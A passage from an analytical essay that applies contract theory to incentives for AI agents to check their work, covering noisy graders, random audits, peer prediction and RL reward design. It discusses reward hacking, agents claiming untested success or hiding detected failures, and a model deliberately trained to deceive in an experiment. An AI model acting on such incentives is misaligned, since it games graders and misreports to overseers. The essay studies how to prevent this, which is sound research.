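Suppose the grader's own tests pass a working program with probability t and a broken one with probability f. A report of "works" earns 1 if those tests pass and −L if they fail, and the safe report earns s as before. The agent still has a perfect test of its own. Running it does at least as well as an unchecked claim if

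c ≤ (1 − q)(s − f + (1 − f)L),

and at least as well as an unchecked safe report if

c ≤ q(t − (1 − t)L − s).

Missed faults (f above 0) make the first condition harder to meet, because the agent gets away with some false claims. False alarms (t below 1) make the second harder to meet, because the penalty also falls on some true claims. When q = 0.9, c = 0.05 and there is no penalty, s can be anywhere from 0.5 to about 0.94 with a perfect grader. If the grader passes 95% of working programs and 20% of broken ones, the range shrinks to 0.7–0.89. A penalty of 4 removes the lower limit but reduces the upper limit to 0.69.

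### What a noisy grader can still pay for

Xia proves that when there are two states, such as a program that works or is broken, a principal with any informative signal, however noisy, can get the agent to acquire any information it is able to acquire. The principal does this by magnifying the payments. If the grader passes 70% of working programs and 30% of broken ones, a payment of 1.75 after a pass and −0.75 after a fail averages 1 for a working program and 0 for a broken one, as if the grader saw the truth. A noisier signal requires larger amounts, and it leaves the agent a larger surplus if the principal cannot impose fines.

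With three or more states, some signals are not good enough, even if each state has its own most likely result. Adapting one of Xia's examples, suppose a program may be sound, fragile or broken, and the grader returns "pass", "unclear" or "fail" with these probabilities:

| State | Pass | Unclear | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Fragile | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Broken | 0 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

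The middle row is the average of the other two, so for any report, an agent that knows the program is fragile expects the same payment as one that thinks the program is equally likely to be sound or broken. No contract based on this grader can reward the agent for telling those two situations apart.

Xia also assumes that the agent can learn about the grader's result only by learning about the state. A coding agent that can read or predict the hidden tests violates this assumption, because it can learn what the tests will show without learning whether the program works.

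When two graders are both informative, the better one is the one that motivates the agent more cheaply. For two states and a grader that returns pass or fail, Xia shows that one grader is always at least as cheap as another, whatever the agent's costs and whatever it should learn, if and only if both of these quantities are at least as large:

(1 − f)/(1 − t) − f/t and t/f − (1 − t)/(1 − f).

Each measures how much incentive the principal gets for each unit of surplus it leaves the agent. Xia's example compares these graders:

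| Grader | Passes working programs | Passes broken programs | First quantity | Second quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| B | 50% | 20% | 1.20 | 1.88 |

Grader A is always cheaper, although neither grader is more informative in the usual sense. A pass from B is slightly stronger evidence that the program works, while a fail from A is stronger evidence that it is broken.

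This ranking is based on money, and it can reverse when the reward is capped. If every payment must lie between 0 and 1 and the agent has a perfect test, the best rule using grader A supports a test costing up to 0.055 at q = 0.9, compared with 0.051 for grader B. At q = 0.99, the limit is slightly higher for B, at 0.0059 compared with 0.0057 for A. When failures are rare, it matters most that the grader passes few broken programs.

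Reinforcement learning has a similar threshold. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO as a competition between good and bad answers. If p is the share of bad answers, it changes at a rate proportional to

−(t − f) p²(1 − p)²/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Bad answers die out whenever the grader passes good answers more often than bad ones, and take over when it does the opposite. If it passes both equally often, training favours neither. As long as the grader favours good answers, noise affects only how quickly the bad ones die out. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python with artificial errors in the grading, and its accuracy on new problems rose or fell as the theory predicted.

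*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) indicates how large the effect is. The model's peak score on unit tests was 0.892 with 5% false positives and 5% false negatives, 0.869 with 30% of each, and 0.781 with 50% of each. At 50%, a pass carries no information about the program, so 0.781 serves as a rough baseline. Nearly all of these figures come from single runs.

These results are less reassuring for checking than for writing code, because checking takes effort that noise does not reduce. Suppose a program is equally likely to work or not, and the agent earns 1 when its verdict matches the grader's. With a perfect grader, a perfect test raises the agent's average score from 0.5 to 1, so the agent would give up as much as 0.5 to run it. With grader A, the test raises the average only to 0.7, a gain of 0.2. If the agent must give up 0.3 to run the test, it should do so with the perfect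 grader but not with grader A. The noise therefore changes whether the agent should test, not just how fast it would learn to.

### Examining only some of the claims

A developer can check a random sample of claims with an expensive grader that is always right, instead of using a cheap one that is often wrong. Suppose the developer examines each claim of success with probability a. A claim earns 1 if it is not examined or is found to be true, and loses L if it is found to be false.

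A false claim then earns 1 with probability 1 − a and −L with probability a, which averages 1 − a(1 + L). An agent that claims "works" without testing expects

q + (1 − q)(1 − a(1 + L)),

while one that tests and reports the result expects q + (1 − q)s − c, as before. Testing does at least as well if

a(1 + L) ≥ 1 − s + c/(1 − q).

For a = 0.2, s = 0.5, c = 0.05 and q = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so 1 + L must be at least 5 and the penalty L at least 4. The comparison with an unchecked safe report doesn't change, because the audits affect neither that report nor a true claim.

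Only the product a(1 + L) matters to this agent, so the developer can audit less by punishing more. If something limits the penalty, the developer has to audit more. With s = 0.5 and c = 0.05, the smallest audit rates are:

| Largest possible penalty | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.95 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% | not possible | not possible |
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 75% | not possible |
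| 4 | 12% | 20% | 30% | not possible |
| 9 | 6% | 10% | 15% | 55% |
| 19 | 3% | 5% | 7.5% | 27.5% |

The required audit rate rises as the agent becomes more reliable, because a more reliable agent has less reason of its own to check its work. An auditor trying to catch as many false claims as possible would instead concentrate on tasks where the agent often fails.

A higher safe payment also lowers the required audit rate. At q = 0.9 with no penalty, raising s from 0.5 to 0.83 lowers the rate from 100% to 67%. In the earlier example where the work itself cost 0.1, 0.83 was the highest safe payment at which the agent would still do the work.

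Audits can be frequent enough to make the agent report failures it knows about, but not frequent enough to make it test. An agent that has seen its test fail prefers the safe report if a(1 + L) is at least 1 − s. That threshold is 0.5 here, half the threshold for testing. With L = 4 and an audit rate of 15%, a false claim earns 0.25 on average and the safe report earns 0.5, so the agent would admit any failure it knew about. But it earns 0.925 by claiming "works" without testing and 0.90 by testing, so it doesn't test.

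### Paying for a second opinion

A developer can also look at an inexpensive signal before deciding what to examine. *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues) studies a principal who first gets a free, rough evaluation and can then pay for a better one. In the paper's example, a company buys code from an AI provider that may secretly use a weaker model to save money. Compiling the code gives the company a rough idea of its quality, and hiring a programmer to review it gives a better one. The contract states which first results lead to a review and what the provider earns in each case.

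Inspection can cost as much as the parties would gain from working together. Suppose good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the company, the free signal carries no information, and an inspection costs 1. If the company pays 1 for the work and 1 for the inspection, it is left with zero, the same as if it had bought nothing. If the provider could be trusted, the company could skip the inspection and the work would create a surplus of 1.

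Random inspection seems to solve this problem too easily. The company can halve the chance of an inspection and double the payment that depends on it without changing the provider's incentives, and it can keep doing so. Garbuz and colleagues show that there is generally no best contract, because a rarer inspection with a larger payment is always cheaper. The same is true of the audit condition when nothing limits L.

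Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) show in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* that either of two restrictions ensures that a best contract exists. The first is that the company cannot commit in advance to how often it will inspect. The second is that the payment after an inspection can never exceed the payment without one. Since payments also cannot be negative, an inspection can at most cancel the payment. The first row of the audit table shows this case for the coding agent, where the developer must examine every claim at q = 0.9.

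Saig and colleagues computed the best contracts for data from two benchmarks. One contains answers to 805 prompts, and the provider chooses among three OpenAI models. The free signal is whether an answer is longer than 250 characters, and the costly one is a human comparison with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. Under the best contract, the buyer inspects only short answers, and pays $0.47 for a short answer that wins the comparison, nothing for one that loses, and $0.03 for a long answer. If each winning answer is worth $2 to the buyer, the buyer gains $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt.

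The other benchmark is SWE-bench, where the buyer first sees the results of two tests and can then pay for eight more. Under the best contract, the buyer runs the extra tests after both initial tests pass if tests are cheap. As tests become more expensive, the buyer runs the extra ones only after both initial tests fail, and eventually not at all.

In both studies the provider's hidden choice is which model to use, and Saig and colleagues calculated the provider's response instead of observing it. The same idea still suits the coding agent, whose own report is a free first signal. In the audit condition the developer never examines a safe report, so at a = 0.2 and q = 0.9, an agent that tests and reports honestly is audited on only 18% of its tasks.

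### Verifying a few answers in training

Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, tested occasional verification on language models. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters learned to solve arithmetic problems. Each prompt included a classmate's suggested answer, which was right 30% of the time. Half of the reward that needed no verification came from a predictor of whether the model's answer was right, and half came from agreeing with the classmate.

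Trained on this reward alone, the model learned to copy. It ended up giving the classmate's answer 99.7% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 31.8%. Wang then verified a random sample of answers and compared two ways of using the results:

| Use of the verified answers | Share verified | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.8% |
| True score replaces the free reward | 5% | 32.0% |
| True score replaces the free reward | 20% | 44.8% |
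| Corrected reward | 5% | 96.5% |
| Corrected reward | 20% | 98.6% |
| Every answer verified | 100% | 98.2% |

The corrected reward is

R = Ỹ + V(Y − Ỹ)/ρ,

where Ỹ is the free reward, Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, V is 1 if the answer was verified and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the share of answers verified. Dividing by ρ makes each verified error count for all those that nobody examined, so the reward is right on average.

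The audit condition helps explain the difference. Suppose a false claim would earn 1 if nobody examined it. If the developer only replaces the reward with the true score, the claim earns 0 when caught, so L = 0 and a(1 + L) = 0.05 at a 5% audit rate. Under the corrected reward, it earns 1 − 1/0.05 = −19 when caught, so L = 19 and a(1 + L) = 1. For the coding agent, this is equivalent to having every claim examined without a penalty.

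The large, rare corrections make training noisier. For a given answer, the variance of the corrected reward is (1/ρ − 1)(Y − Ỹ)², so a free reward that is usually close to the truth reduces the noise. When Wang verified 5% of answers, accuracy averaged over training and across three runs was 93.8% with the corrected reward and 90.1% with the verified answers alone.

The arithmetic experiment shows that rare verification can stop a model from exploiting a flawed reward, but the model had nothing to check before answering. In another of Wang's experiments, the same Qwen model could make a check. It read 16 lines of a sensor log and answered yes or no. The right answer depended on one, two or three hidden events, and for each event a single line of the log gave an imperfect prediction.

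Wang's method verified the final answer in 10% of training episodes and revealed the hidden events in 25%, using them to teach the model what to notice in the log. The comparison method used the same budget only to verify final answers. With two events, Wang's method solved 8 of 10 versions of the task and the comparison method solved 2. With three events, Wang's method again solved 8 and the comparison method solved none. Even verifying every final answer solved none of the five versions tried with either number of events, because a final answer combines all the events and gives little guidance about any one of them.

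In some runs, the model could also see one hidden event before answering, for a deduction of 0.05 from its score. With two events, by Wang's formulas, the best average score was 0.82 without this check and 0.85 with it, after the deduction. But none of the trained language models used the check in the final evaluation, whichever training method Wang had used. The possible gain was small, and a model that had not learned to read the log would have gained nothing from seeing a single event.

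### Comparing reports with each other

Whitmeyer and Zhang's "hopeless" case, in which nobody can ever verify the answer, assumes that the agent is the only source of information. *Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, uses other agents as additional sources. It pays agents according to how well their reports predict those of other agents on the same question.

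Suppose a program is equally likely to work or not, and two agents each run a test that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Their results agree 82% of the time. If one agent guesses while the other tests, they agree only half the time, so rewarding agreement gives each agent a reason to test if the other does. But if both agents always report "works", they agree every time without testing anything.

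Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a score that makes this particular collusion unprofitable:

score = log P(other's answer | this answer) − log P(other's answer).

A third model, called the expert, supplies the probabilities. The score measures how much one answer helps the expert predict the other answer. If everyone always says "works", the expert can already predict every answer, so the score is 0. For the two agents that run the test and report honestly, the score averages about 0.22.

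Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by reporting dishonestly when everyone else reports honestly. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives agents a higher reward. The proof assumes that all agents and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related. Without that assumption, the result still holds approximately if the pool of agents and experts is large and their beliefs are drawn independently from the same population.

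In the training experiment, they first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. The answers came from four copies of the model, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert was a model about sixty times smaller. Its scores were a better training signal than direct judgments from a 7-billion-parameter model.

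The experiment examined whether the score could expose a copy that was deliberately different from the others. The problem is harder when all the copies make the same mistake. Suppose that instead of running the test, each copy glances at the code and forms an impression that is right 70% of the time. Because the copies are identical, they all form the same impression, so their reports always agree. The score then averages 0.69, three times what they would get by testing. If one copy runs the test while the other still relies on the glance, they agree only 66% of the time, so the score discourages the better check.

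Qiu and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it takes each agent's private answer as given. An agent that honestly reports a poor first impression therefore counts as truthful. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that the method also needs a real statistical link between what the agent learned and the report used to score it. Without one, a constant report does at least as well as an honest one. When copies only glance at the code, their reports are very strongly linked, but the link comes from their shared habits as well as from the program. A developer could reduce the shared errors by comparing different models, or by giving the copies different evidence, so that the program is the main thing their reports have in common.

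### Evidence that the agent can hide but not forge

Sometimes the agent can prove what it found. A failing test, for example, is proof if the grader can rerun it and see that it exposes a real fault. The agent can withhold such a test but cannot produce one for a sound program.

*Brave New Data* studies how to pay for such evidence. A buyer must choose between two actions and hires an expert who already has a private opinion about which is right. The expert chooses which action to seek proof for and how much effort e, between 0 and 1, to put into the search. If that action is right, the expert finds the proof with probability e. The search costs κe²/2, where a higher κ means a more expensive search.

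The best contract pays the expert only for proof, and the payments do not depend on the opinion the expert reports beforehand. The coding agent needed a payment for "not confirmed" because it could otherwise earn more by claiming success without evidence. It has no such incentive if unsupported claims earn nothing.

The reward needed for proof still depends on how likely the agent is to find it. Suppose the coding agent's test costs 0.05 and its program works nine times in ten. If the test can prove that the program works, a reward of 0.056 for that proof is enough. If it can only prove that the program is broken, the reward must be 0.5, because the agent collects it one time in ten. When the probability q that the program works is above 0.95, even a reward of 1 is too small. An agent that can plant a fault could also present real proof of it, so a reward for proving faults suits an outside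 tester better than the program's author.

When searching is easy, the buyer in *Brave New Data* does best to pay equally for proof of either answer. The expert then looks for proof of the answer it already thinks more likely. Finding that proof only confirms what the buyer would have done, but failing to find it can change the decision. Suppose the expert is 70% sure that a program works and searches for proof that it works, with effort 0.8. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the program works falls to 32%. With effort 0.2, it falls only to 65%, and the buyer would still use the program.

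Once κ exceeds about 0.10, the buyer does better by rewarding proof of only one answer, even though both answers matter equally. At that point, the reward for each proof rises from about 0.161 to 0.185, but the chance of paying it drops from 73% to 45%. Some experts now look for proof of the answer they think less likely, and finding it changes the buyer's decision. Above κ ≈ 0.28, the best reward drops sharply. Some experts who already favour the rewarded answer then search and get paid for proof that doesn't change the decision.

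The buyer can draw conclusions from the expert's silence because the contract makes the expert's effort predictable. If a coding agent may not have searched for faults at all, its report that it found none is weak evidence that none exist, unless the grader has a log of its checks that the agent could not have forged.

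## Which assumptions about hired experts hold for a trained model?

The results so far describe a hired expert. Checking takes effort whatever the contract pays, and the expert can refuse the job. The client wants to spend as little as possible but usually cannot impose fines. Many of the results also assume that the client knows how much effort a check takes and what it can reveal. Training a model differs from hiring an expert on nearly every point, and some of the differences make the designer's problem easier.

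### What a check costs a model

An employee who runs a long test gives up time and energy, even if the employer measures neither. A training algorithm such as GRPO responds only to the reward. It therefore discourages a model from running the test only to the extent that doing so lowers the average reward, which it may not do at all.

Some designers penalize response length. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version, in which the model receives 1 for a right answer and loses a small amount in proportion to the length of its response. At 0.00001 per token, a test that adds 2,000 tokens reduces the reward by 0.02.

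*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) penalizes only tokens beyond a target. The reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus λ times the fraction by which the response exceeds the target. With λ = 0.1 and a target of 4,000 tokens, a 2,000-token check lowers the reward by 0.05 if the rest of the response used 4,000 tokens, and does not change it if the rest used only 2,000. The reward cannot fall below −1, so a wrong answer gets −1 at any length, and a check that leaves the model with a wrong answer carries no penalty.

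A length limit penalises checking even without an explicit penalty, because a check can use up the tokens the model needs to finish. Chang and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model 8,192 tokens per maths problem and examined the responses that hit the limit. On average across four sets of problems, 23.2% of these responses already contained the right answer, but the model had kept going, mostly rechecking, until it ran out of tokens.

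Suppose a check raises a model's chance of running out of tokens by two percentage points, and finished answers are right 90% of the time. The check then lowers the model's expected reward by 0.018 times the reward for a right answer. Doubling every reward does not make the model more inclined to check, because it doubles both the value of the check and the loss from an unfinished answer. A larger reward can persuade a hired expert to check, because the effort involved stays the same.

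A check can also lower an agent's reward by exposing a failure that the grader would have missed. Suppose a pass earns 1, "not confirmed" earns nothing, the grader passes 20% of broken programs, and the coding agent's program works nine times in ten. An agent that tests and admits its failures gives up an average of 0.2 on each broken program, which lowers its expected reward by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 even if the test uses no tokens. It would earn more by not testing, or by testing and hiding the failures.

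If none of these costs applies, c is zero and the earlier conditions become much easier to meet. At q = 0.99 and c = 0.05, the agent had to stand to lose about four times what a true claim earns. With a free test and a perfect grader, a safe payment of 0.01 is enough. The behaviour with the highest average reward then includes the test, but testing adds only 0.0001 to that average, which may be too small a difference for training to pick up.

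When the gain from testing is zero, as under a pass/fail reward for an agent that cannot repair anything, training does not favor keeping the test. Whitmeyer and Zhang allow for an expert who enjoys learning by subtracting the enjoyment from the cost. A model may similarly have a habit of testing from earlier training, but further training can change that habit, whereas their expert's tastes are fixed.

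Models that solve maths problems can also check too much when checking has little downside for them. Chang and colleagues found that the small DeepSeek model's first complete answer matched its final one in 95.78% of its solutions to one set of problems. Across six sets, about 40% of the model's reasoning came after it had reached its answer, whether right or wrong. This is consistent with rechecking that has no downside for the model and little benefit. But the model was distilled, meaning it learned by imitating a larger model, so its own rewards do not explain the habit.

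Chang and colleagues penalize only the reasoning that comes after the final answer first appears. This shortened the model's responses by 52.8% and improved its accuracy by 16.3%. They do not regard all verification as wasteful, and their penalty spares checks of the intermediate steps. For a coding agent, however, the valuable test often comes after the program is finished, so a similar penalty would apply to the check the developer wants.

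### Refusing the job and paying for it

A human expert has to find a contract worth accepting. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, the expert can also leave after investigating, which causes problems even when the contract is attractive at the start. In their example, a right report pays about 1, a wrong one pays almost nothing, and the expert could earn 0.65 elsewhere. The expert's best strategy is to accept the contract, investigate in a way the principal didn't intend, and then report if the result is favourable or leave if it isn't.

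A model in training has no outside offer, so the designer does not have to match one. If the model stops early or returns an empty answer, the grader still scores the attempt, so quitting is another report whose score the designer chooses. The designer still has to make quitting less attractive than working and checking.

Rewards also cost the designer nothing. An employer would object to Gromb and Martimort's contract at q = 0.99, which leaves the expert a surplus of a hundred times the cost of the check, but a designer training a model has no reason to. Results about the cheapest contract are therefore mostly irrelevant to training, while results about the strongest incentive under a cap on rewards, such as the V-shaped scoring rule, still apply.

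The usual training objective also favours risk neutrality, because it counts only the average reward. In an example from Liu and Saona, a forecaster earns 100 times the Brier score. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.75 chance and says so earns 93.75 if it happens and 43.75 if it doesn't, an average of 81.25. Saying 0.5 earns 75 for certain, and a sufficiently cautious forecaster prefers that. The training objective favours the truthful report because its average is higher.

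### What negative rewards change

Whitmeyer and Zhang show how limited liability causes much of the expense in the theory. Their agent can investigate as much or as little as it likes, but the cost rises with how far its belief moves. Suppose a program is equally likely to work or not, and the principal wants the agent to investigate until it is 75% sure either way. If the cost is 0.8 times the square of the change in belief, this investigation costs 0.8 × 0.25² = 0.05.

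If a right report earns D more than a wrong one, moving the belief by d raises the agent's average pay by D × d and costs 0.8d². The agent does best to choose d = D/1.6. To get a change of 0.25, the principal must therefore set D at 0.4. Adding the same amount to every payment, or subtracting it, doesn't affect this choice:

| | Right report | Wrong report | Average pay | Surplus over cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
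| No fines allowed | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Fines allowed | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |

Whitmeyer and Zhang prove more generally that the information the principal wants determines the differences between payments for different reports in the same state, but not the level of the payments. With fines, the principal can lower that level until a risk-neutral agent just breaks even, so the information need cost no more than the investigation itself. This holds even if the agent can walk away after investigating. If the agent is risk-averse, any contract that gets the agent to learn something costs more than the investigation, because the payments must vary with the outcome and the principal must compensate the agent for that risk.

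Rewards in training can be negative, but the designer gains nothing by lowering them all by the same amount. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, so both rows of the table would train a model in the same way. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) notes that only the relative differences among rewards in a group matter, and designs its length penalty accordingly. The basic form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying every reward by 100 has no effect either.

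A penalty helps only if it widens a particular gap, as the penalty L for a false claim of success does. If the cost of checking comes from a charge for tokens, the designer can lower that charge instead of widening the gap.

Large penalties can still cause technical problems. Li, Ma and colleagues keep every reward between −1 and 1 because extreme values can lead to destructive updates of the model. The same limits would undo much of the correction to the reward in Wang's experiment with occasional verification. When the grader verifies 5% of answers, a caught error should earn −19. If the designer limits the penalty to −1, the product a(1 + L) falls from 1 to 0.1, and the agent has much less reason to check. The agent then has limited liability after all, because of how training works rather than because of the law.

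Negative rewards also do not help a grader that has no information about the truth. Even with a perfect grader, the designer has to know how much more to reward a right report than a wrong one.

### When the designer does not know the check

The gap of 0.4 in the example is right for only one cost of investigation. If that cost doubles, the agent stops when it is 62.5% sure, and if it halves, the agent continues until it is certain. Designers seldom know these costs in advance, and they may not know every check the agent could run.

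*Robust Incentives for Effort* (Carroll, 2013) proposes judging a contract by its worst case. Suppose the principal knows that the agent can produce output worth 90 at a cost of 10, but the agent may also have options the principal cannot foresee. If the principal pays a third of the output, the known option earns the agent 30 − 10 = 20. The agent will choose another option only if it also earns at least 20 after costs, so the principal always pays the agent at least 20. The principal keeps twice what the agent is paid, and therefore gets at least 40 whatever the agent does. Carroll shows that the contract with the best such guarantee always pays a fixed share of output.

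*Robust incentives for information acquisition* (Carroll, 2019) extends the idea to experts. The principal knows only some of the investigations the expert could make. In the best contract, the expert picks a decision from a limited menu and receives a share of what that decision would have earned in the true state. The contract may also add or subtract an amount that depends on the state.

Applied to the coding agent, this contract leads back to the V-shaped rule. Suppose the developer gains 1 by releasing a working program, loses 9 by releasing a broken one, and gets 0 by holding the program back. The developer should release the program only if the chance that it works is above 0.9. Now pay the agent a ninth of the developer's payoff, and add 1 whenever the program is broken so that no payment is negative:

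| Report | Program works | Program broken |
|---|---|---|
| "Release" | 1/9 | 0 |
| "Hold back" | 0 | 1 |

These payments are the same as those of the V-shaped rule with its tip at 0.9, but here the tip's position depends on the developer's own gains and losses. The developer therefore doesn't need to know how reliable the agent is. For any check and any q, the agent gains a ninth of what the developer gains.

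The guarantee also holds for a trained model. If q = 0.9 and the agent is known to have a perfect test that costs it 0.02, the test is worth 0.9 to the developer. The agent will use another method only if its reward falls by no more than the 0.02 it could save, so the developer loses at most nine times that, or 0.18. Giving the agent a larger share would strengthen the guarantee. An employer has to weigh this against the cost of paying more, but a designer of training rewards can use the largest share that fits under the cap. Carroll limits the menu of decisions partly to keep payments down, and this reason doesn't apply when rewards are free.

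The guarantee depends on rewarding the agent with a share of what the principal actually cares about. If the agent can raise its measured score in a way nobody foresaw, without improving the program, then rewarding it with a share of that score does not protect the principal.

A principal can also learn about the agent by trying different contracts. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies a principal who does not know at first what the agent's possible investigations cost or how much they reveal. In each round, the principal announces a scoring rule, sees which investigation the agent chooses, receives the agent's report and later learns the truth.

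Their method infers costs from the point at which the agent changes its behaviour. Suppose a developer slowly raises the safe payment for the coding agent with q = 0.9, and the agent starts testing when the payment reaches 0.5. At that point, testing raises its average pay by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the test must cost 0.05. The algorithm searches for such switching points, estimates the best rule from them, and mixes in a rule already known to produce the desired investigation, in case the estimates are slightly wrong.

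The principal's total loss over T rounds, compared with using the best rule throughout, grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic terms. The bound on the average loss per round therefore falls tenfold when the number of rounds rises a thousandfold.

This result relies on several conditions:

- The principal can see which investigation the agent chose. Chen and colleagues say that learning the best rule without this remains hard in general. A follow-up, *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification* (2025), suggests designing the work so that the choice is visible, for example by requiring an agent that conducts online surveys to host them on the principal's website.
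- The agent knows its options and chooses the best one in every round, without trying to influence later contracts.
- The principal starts with at least one rule that produces each investigation by a clear margin. Without such rules, the range of payments that produces the desired investigation can be so narrow that no algorithm reliably finds it.

Developers can often meet the condition about visibility, because they keep logs of what a model does in training. The condition about the agent's responses is harder to meet. When the reward changes, a model needs further training to find its best response, so each round of the method could require a long and expensive run.

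*LEASH* shows a simpler adjustment within a single run. It raises the penalty on length when responses are longer than the target on average and lowers it when they are shorter. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this gave 33.9% accuracy with an average of 5,873 tokens, compared with 31.5% and 6,635 tokens under a fixed penalty. For a larger model with a target of 8,000 tokens, the two methods gave nearly identical results, and both left accuracy more than five points below the original model's. The adjustment finds a penalty that produces a chosen length, but the designer still has to decide how much checking that length should allow.

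An agent may also misjudge its own work. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies a principal who knows how the world works but has to learn the agent's mistaken beliefs about it through repeated contracts. An agent that believes it is right 99% of the time, but is actually right 90% of the time, expects only a tenth of the actual benefit of checking for failures. In training, the actual failures determine the average reward, so this mistake matters more for a finished model deciding whether to check.

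### Buying a model's work

The classic problem is almost unchanged when a customer pays a company for work done by a model. The company spends money on computation, can turn the customer away, and keeps whatever it saves.

| Assumption | Model in training | Company selling a model's work |
|---|---|---|
| Checking has a cost of its own | Only through the reward or a limit | Yes, the company pays for tokens |
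| The agent can refuse the contract | No | Yes |
| The principal benefits from paying less | No | Yes |

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a provider that secretly chooses which model to use and how many tokens to spend. If the customer pays per token, the provider has reason to produce needlessly long work or to use a cheaper model than the customer expects. In their contract, the customer instead pays a share α of the result's value.

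They assume that accuracy rises with the number of tokens x but levels off, following

M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and k measures how quickly it gets there. If a token costs the provider c, it spends nothing unless its share is above τ = c/(Mk). Above that, it spends (1/k) ln(α/τ) tokens. If only one model is available, the customer does best to offer a share of √τ, which balances better work against higher payments.

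The customer may have to offer much more to get a better model. Sreenivas and Larson fitted the formula to two Llama models on maths problems, allowing for some tokens that each model uses before it can answer. The smaller model's accuracy levels off at 50% and the larger one's at 82%. They assumed that a token from the larger model costs four times as much. The provider then switches to the larger model only when its share reaches about 37%, and by their formulas the switch raises accuracy from about 47% to about 71%. A customer who knew only about the smaller model would offer a share of about 14%. In this example the customer does better by offering just enough to trigger the switch, because they keep the equivalent of about 45 points of accuracy, compared with 37 if they offer 14%.

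Sreenivas and Larson also had a learning algorithm act as the provider, choosing a model and a token budget and observing the profit. With these two models, it learned to switch at a share of 41%. In most of the other pairs they tested, it also learned to switch close to the predicted point. This suggests that a profit-seeking provider could find the predicted behaviour by trial and error, but the experiment does not show how the language models themselves respond to rewards.

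Like any bonus for good output, the contract gives the provider no reason to pay for a final check that only tells the customer whether the answer is right. To get that check, the customer would have to pay for the report as well as the answer, and the findings on cheap contracts, fines and inspections would then apply directly. Sreenivas and Larson's main model assumes that the customer can verify quality for free, so it does not address inspection.

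### How much the comparison can support

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes a much broader claim for the comparison between AI systems and hired agents. It argues that hidden information and conflicting goals among AI agents create problems structurally equivalent to those economists study, and that better reward signals alone will not solve them.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to derive reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designer wants, from contract theory. They build on a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that agents shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones. In Wang and Huang's version, the agent divides limited effort among several qualities of the work, and the grader measures only some of them. A number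 λ between 0 and 1 represents how far the grade, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour.

Suppose the designer cares equally about writing the program, which the grader measures, and checking it, which the grader doesn't. Suppose also that the value of each activity rises with the square root of the effort spent on it. The designer would then want the effort split evenly. An agent that gives writing full weight but checking a weight of only 1 − λ spends 20% of its effort on checking when λ = 0.5, and about 4% when λ = 0.8.

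Wang and Huang need only assume that a model behaves as if it calculated this, which researchers could test by checking whether its choices stay consistent as budgets and prices change. They also point out that models have an advantage over employees as subjects of study, because researchers can often inspect a reward model and work out how strongly it responds to each quality. That would let researchers predict which qualities a model will neglect before it is released. Wang and Huang leave the experiments to future work.

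The main result, that unmeasured qualities receive less effort, follows closely from the model's assumption that they carry less weight. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) likewise assumes that an AI agent values a proxy score alongside its firm's profits, then studies how the agent diverts capacity from useful work. Such models can show the effects of a conflict of goals, but not whether training will create one.

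Wang and Huang make the more ambitious claim that the share of qualities a grader can measure falls towards zero as tools multiply, unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. They assume that every tool adds a quality to measure, and that many pairs of tools add another. If every pair does, five tools create 15 qualities and 20 tools create 210. A grader that can measure three qualities per tool covers all 15 with five tools, but only 29% of the 210 with 20 tools.

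A single score for the whole task would create no distortion if it equaled the developer's true valuation, however many qualities went into it. Wang and Huang argue that a single score can't solve the problem because one number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. That argument is unconvincing because distortion depends on which qualities can change the score. For example, the result of a hidden test that runs the whole program may depend on hundreds of interactions between the program's parts, although it would not show whether the agent had checked any of them. Wang and Huang also suggest that sufficiently capable agents will start to undermine their graders, but they explicitly present this as a conjecture.

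Most principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they cannot rule out an AI system doing something harmful that nobody foresaw. Carroll's work is a partial exception. Few models include an agent that reasons much better than its principal. The models' conclusions can also depend heavily on details of the task, so it is risky to apply results about consultants or fund managers to AI systems in general.

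Unforeseen actions are less of a problem when the question is only about checking, because a designer can list the main options: run the test or skip it, and report the result truthfully or not. But the details matter just as much here. Accuracy grading failed when the test was noisy, so a designer who borrows a payment rule from contract theory has to know which kind of test the model will run.

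## Does training follow the incentives as a rational expert would?

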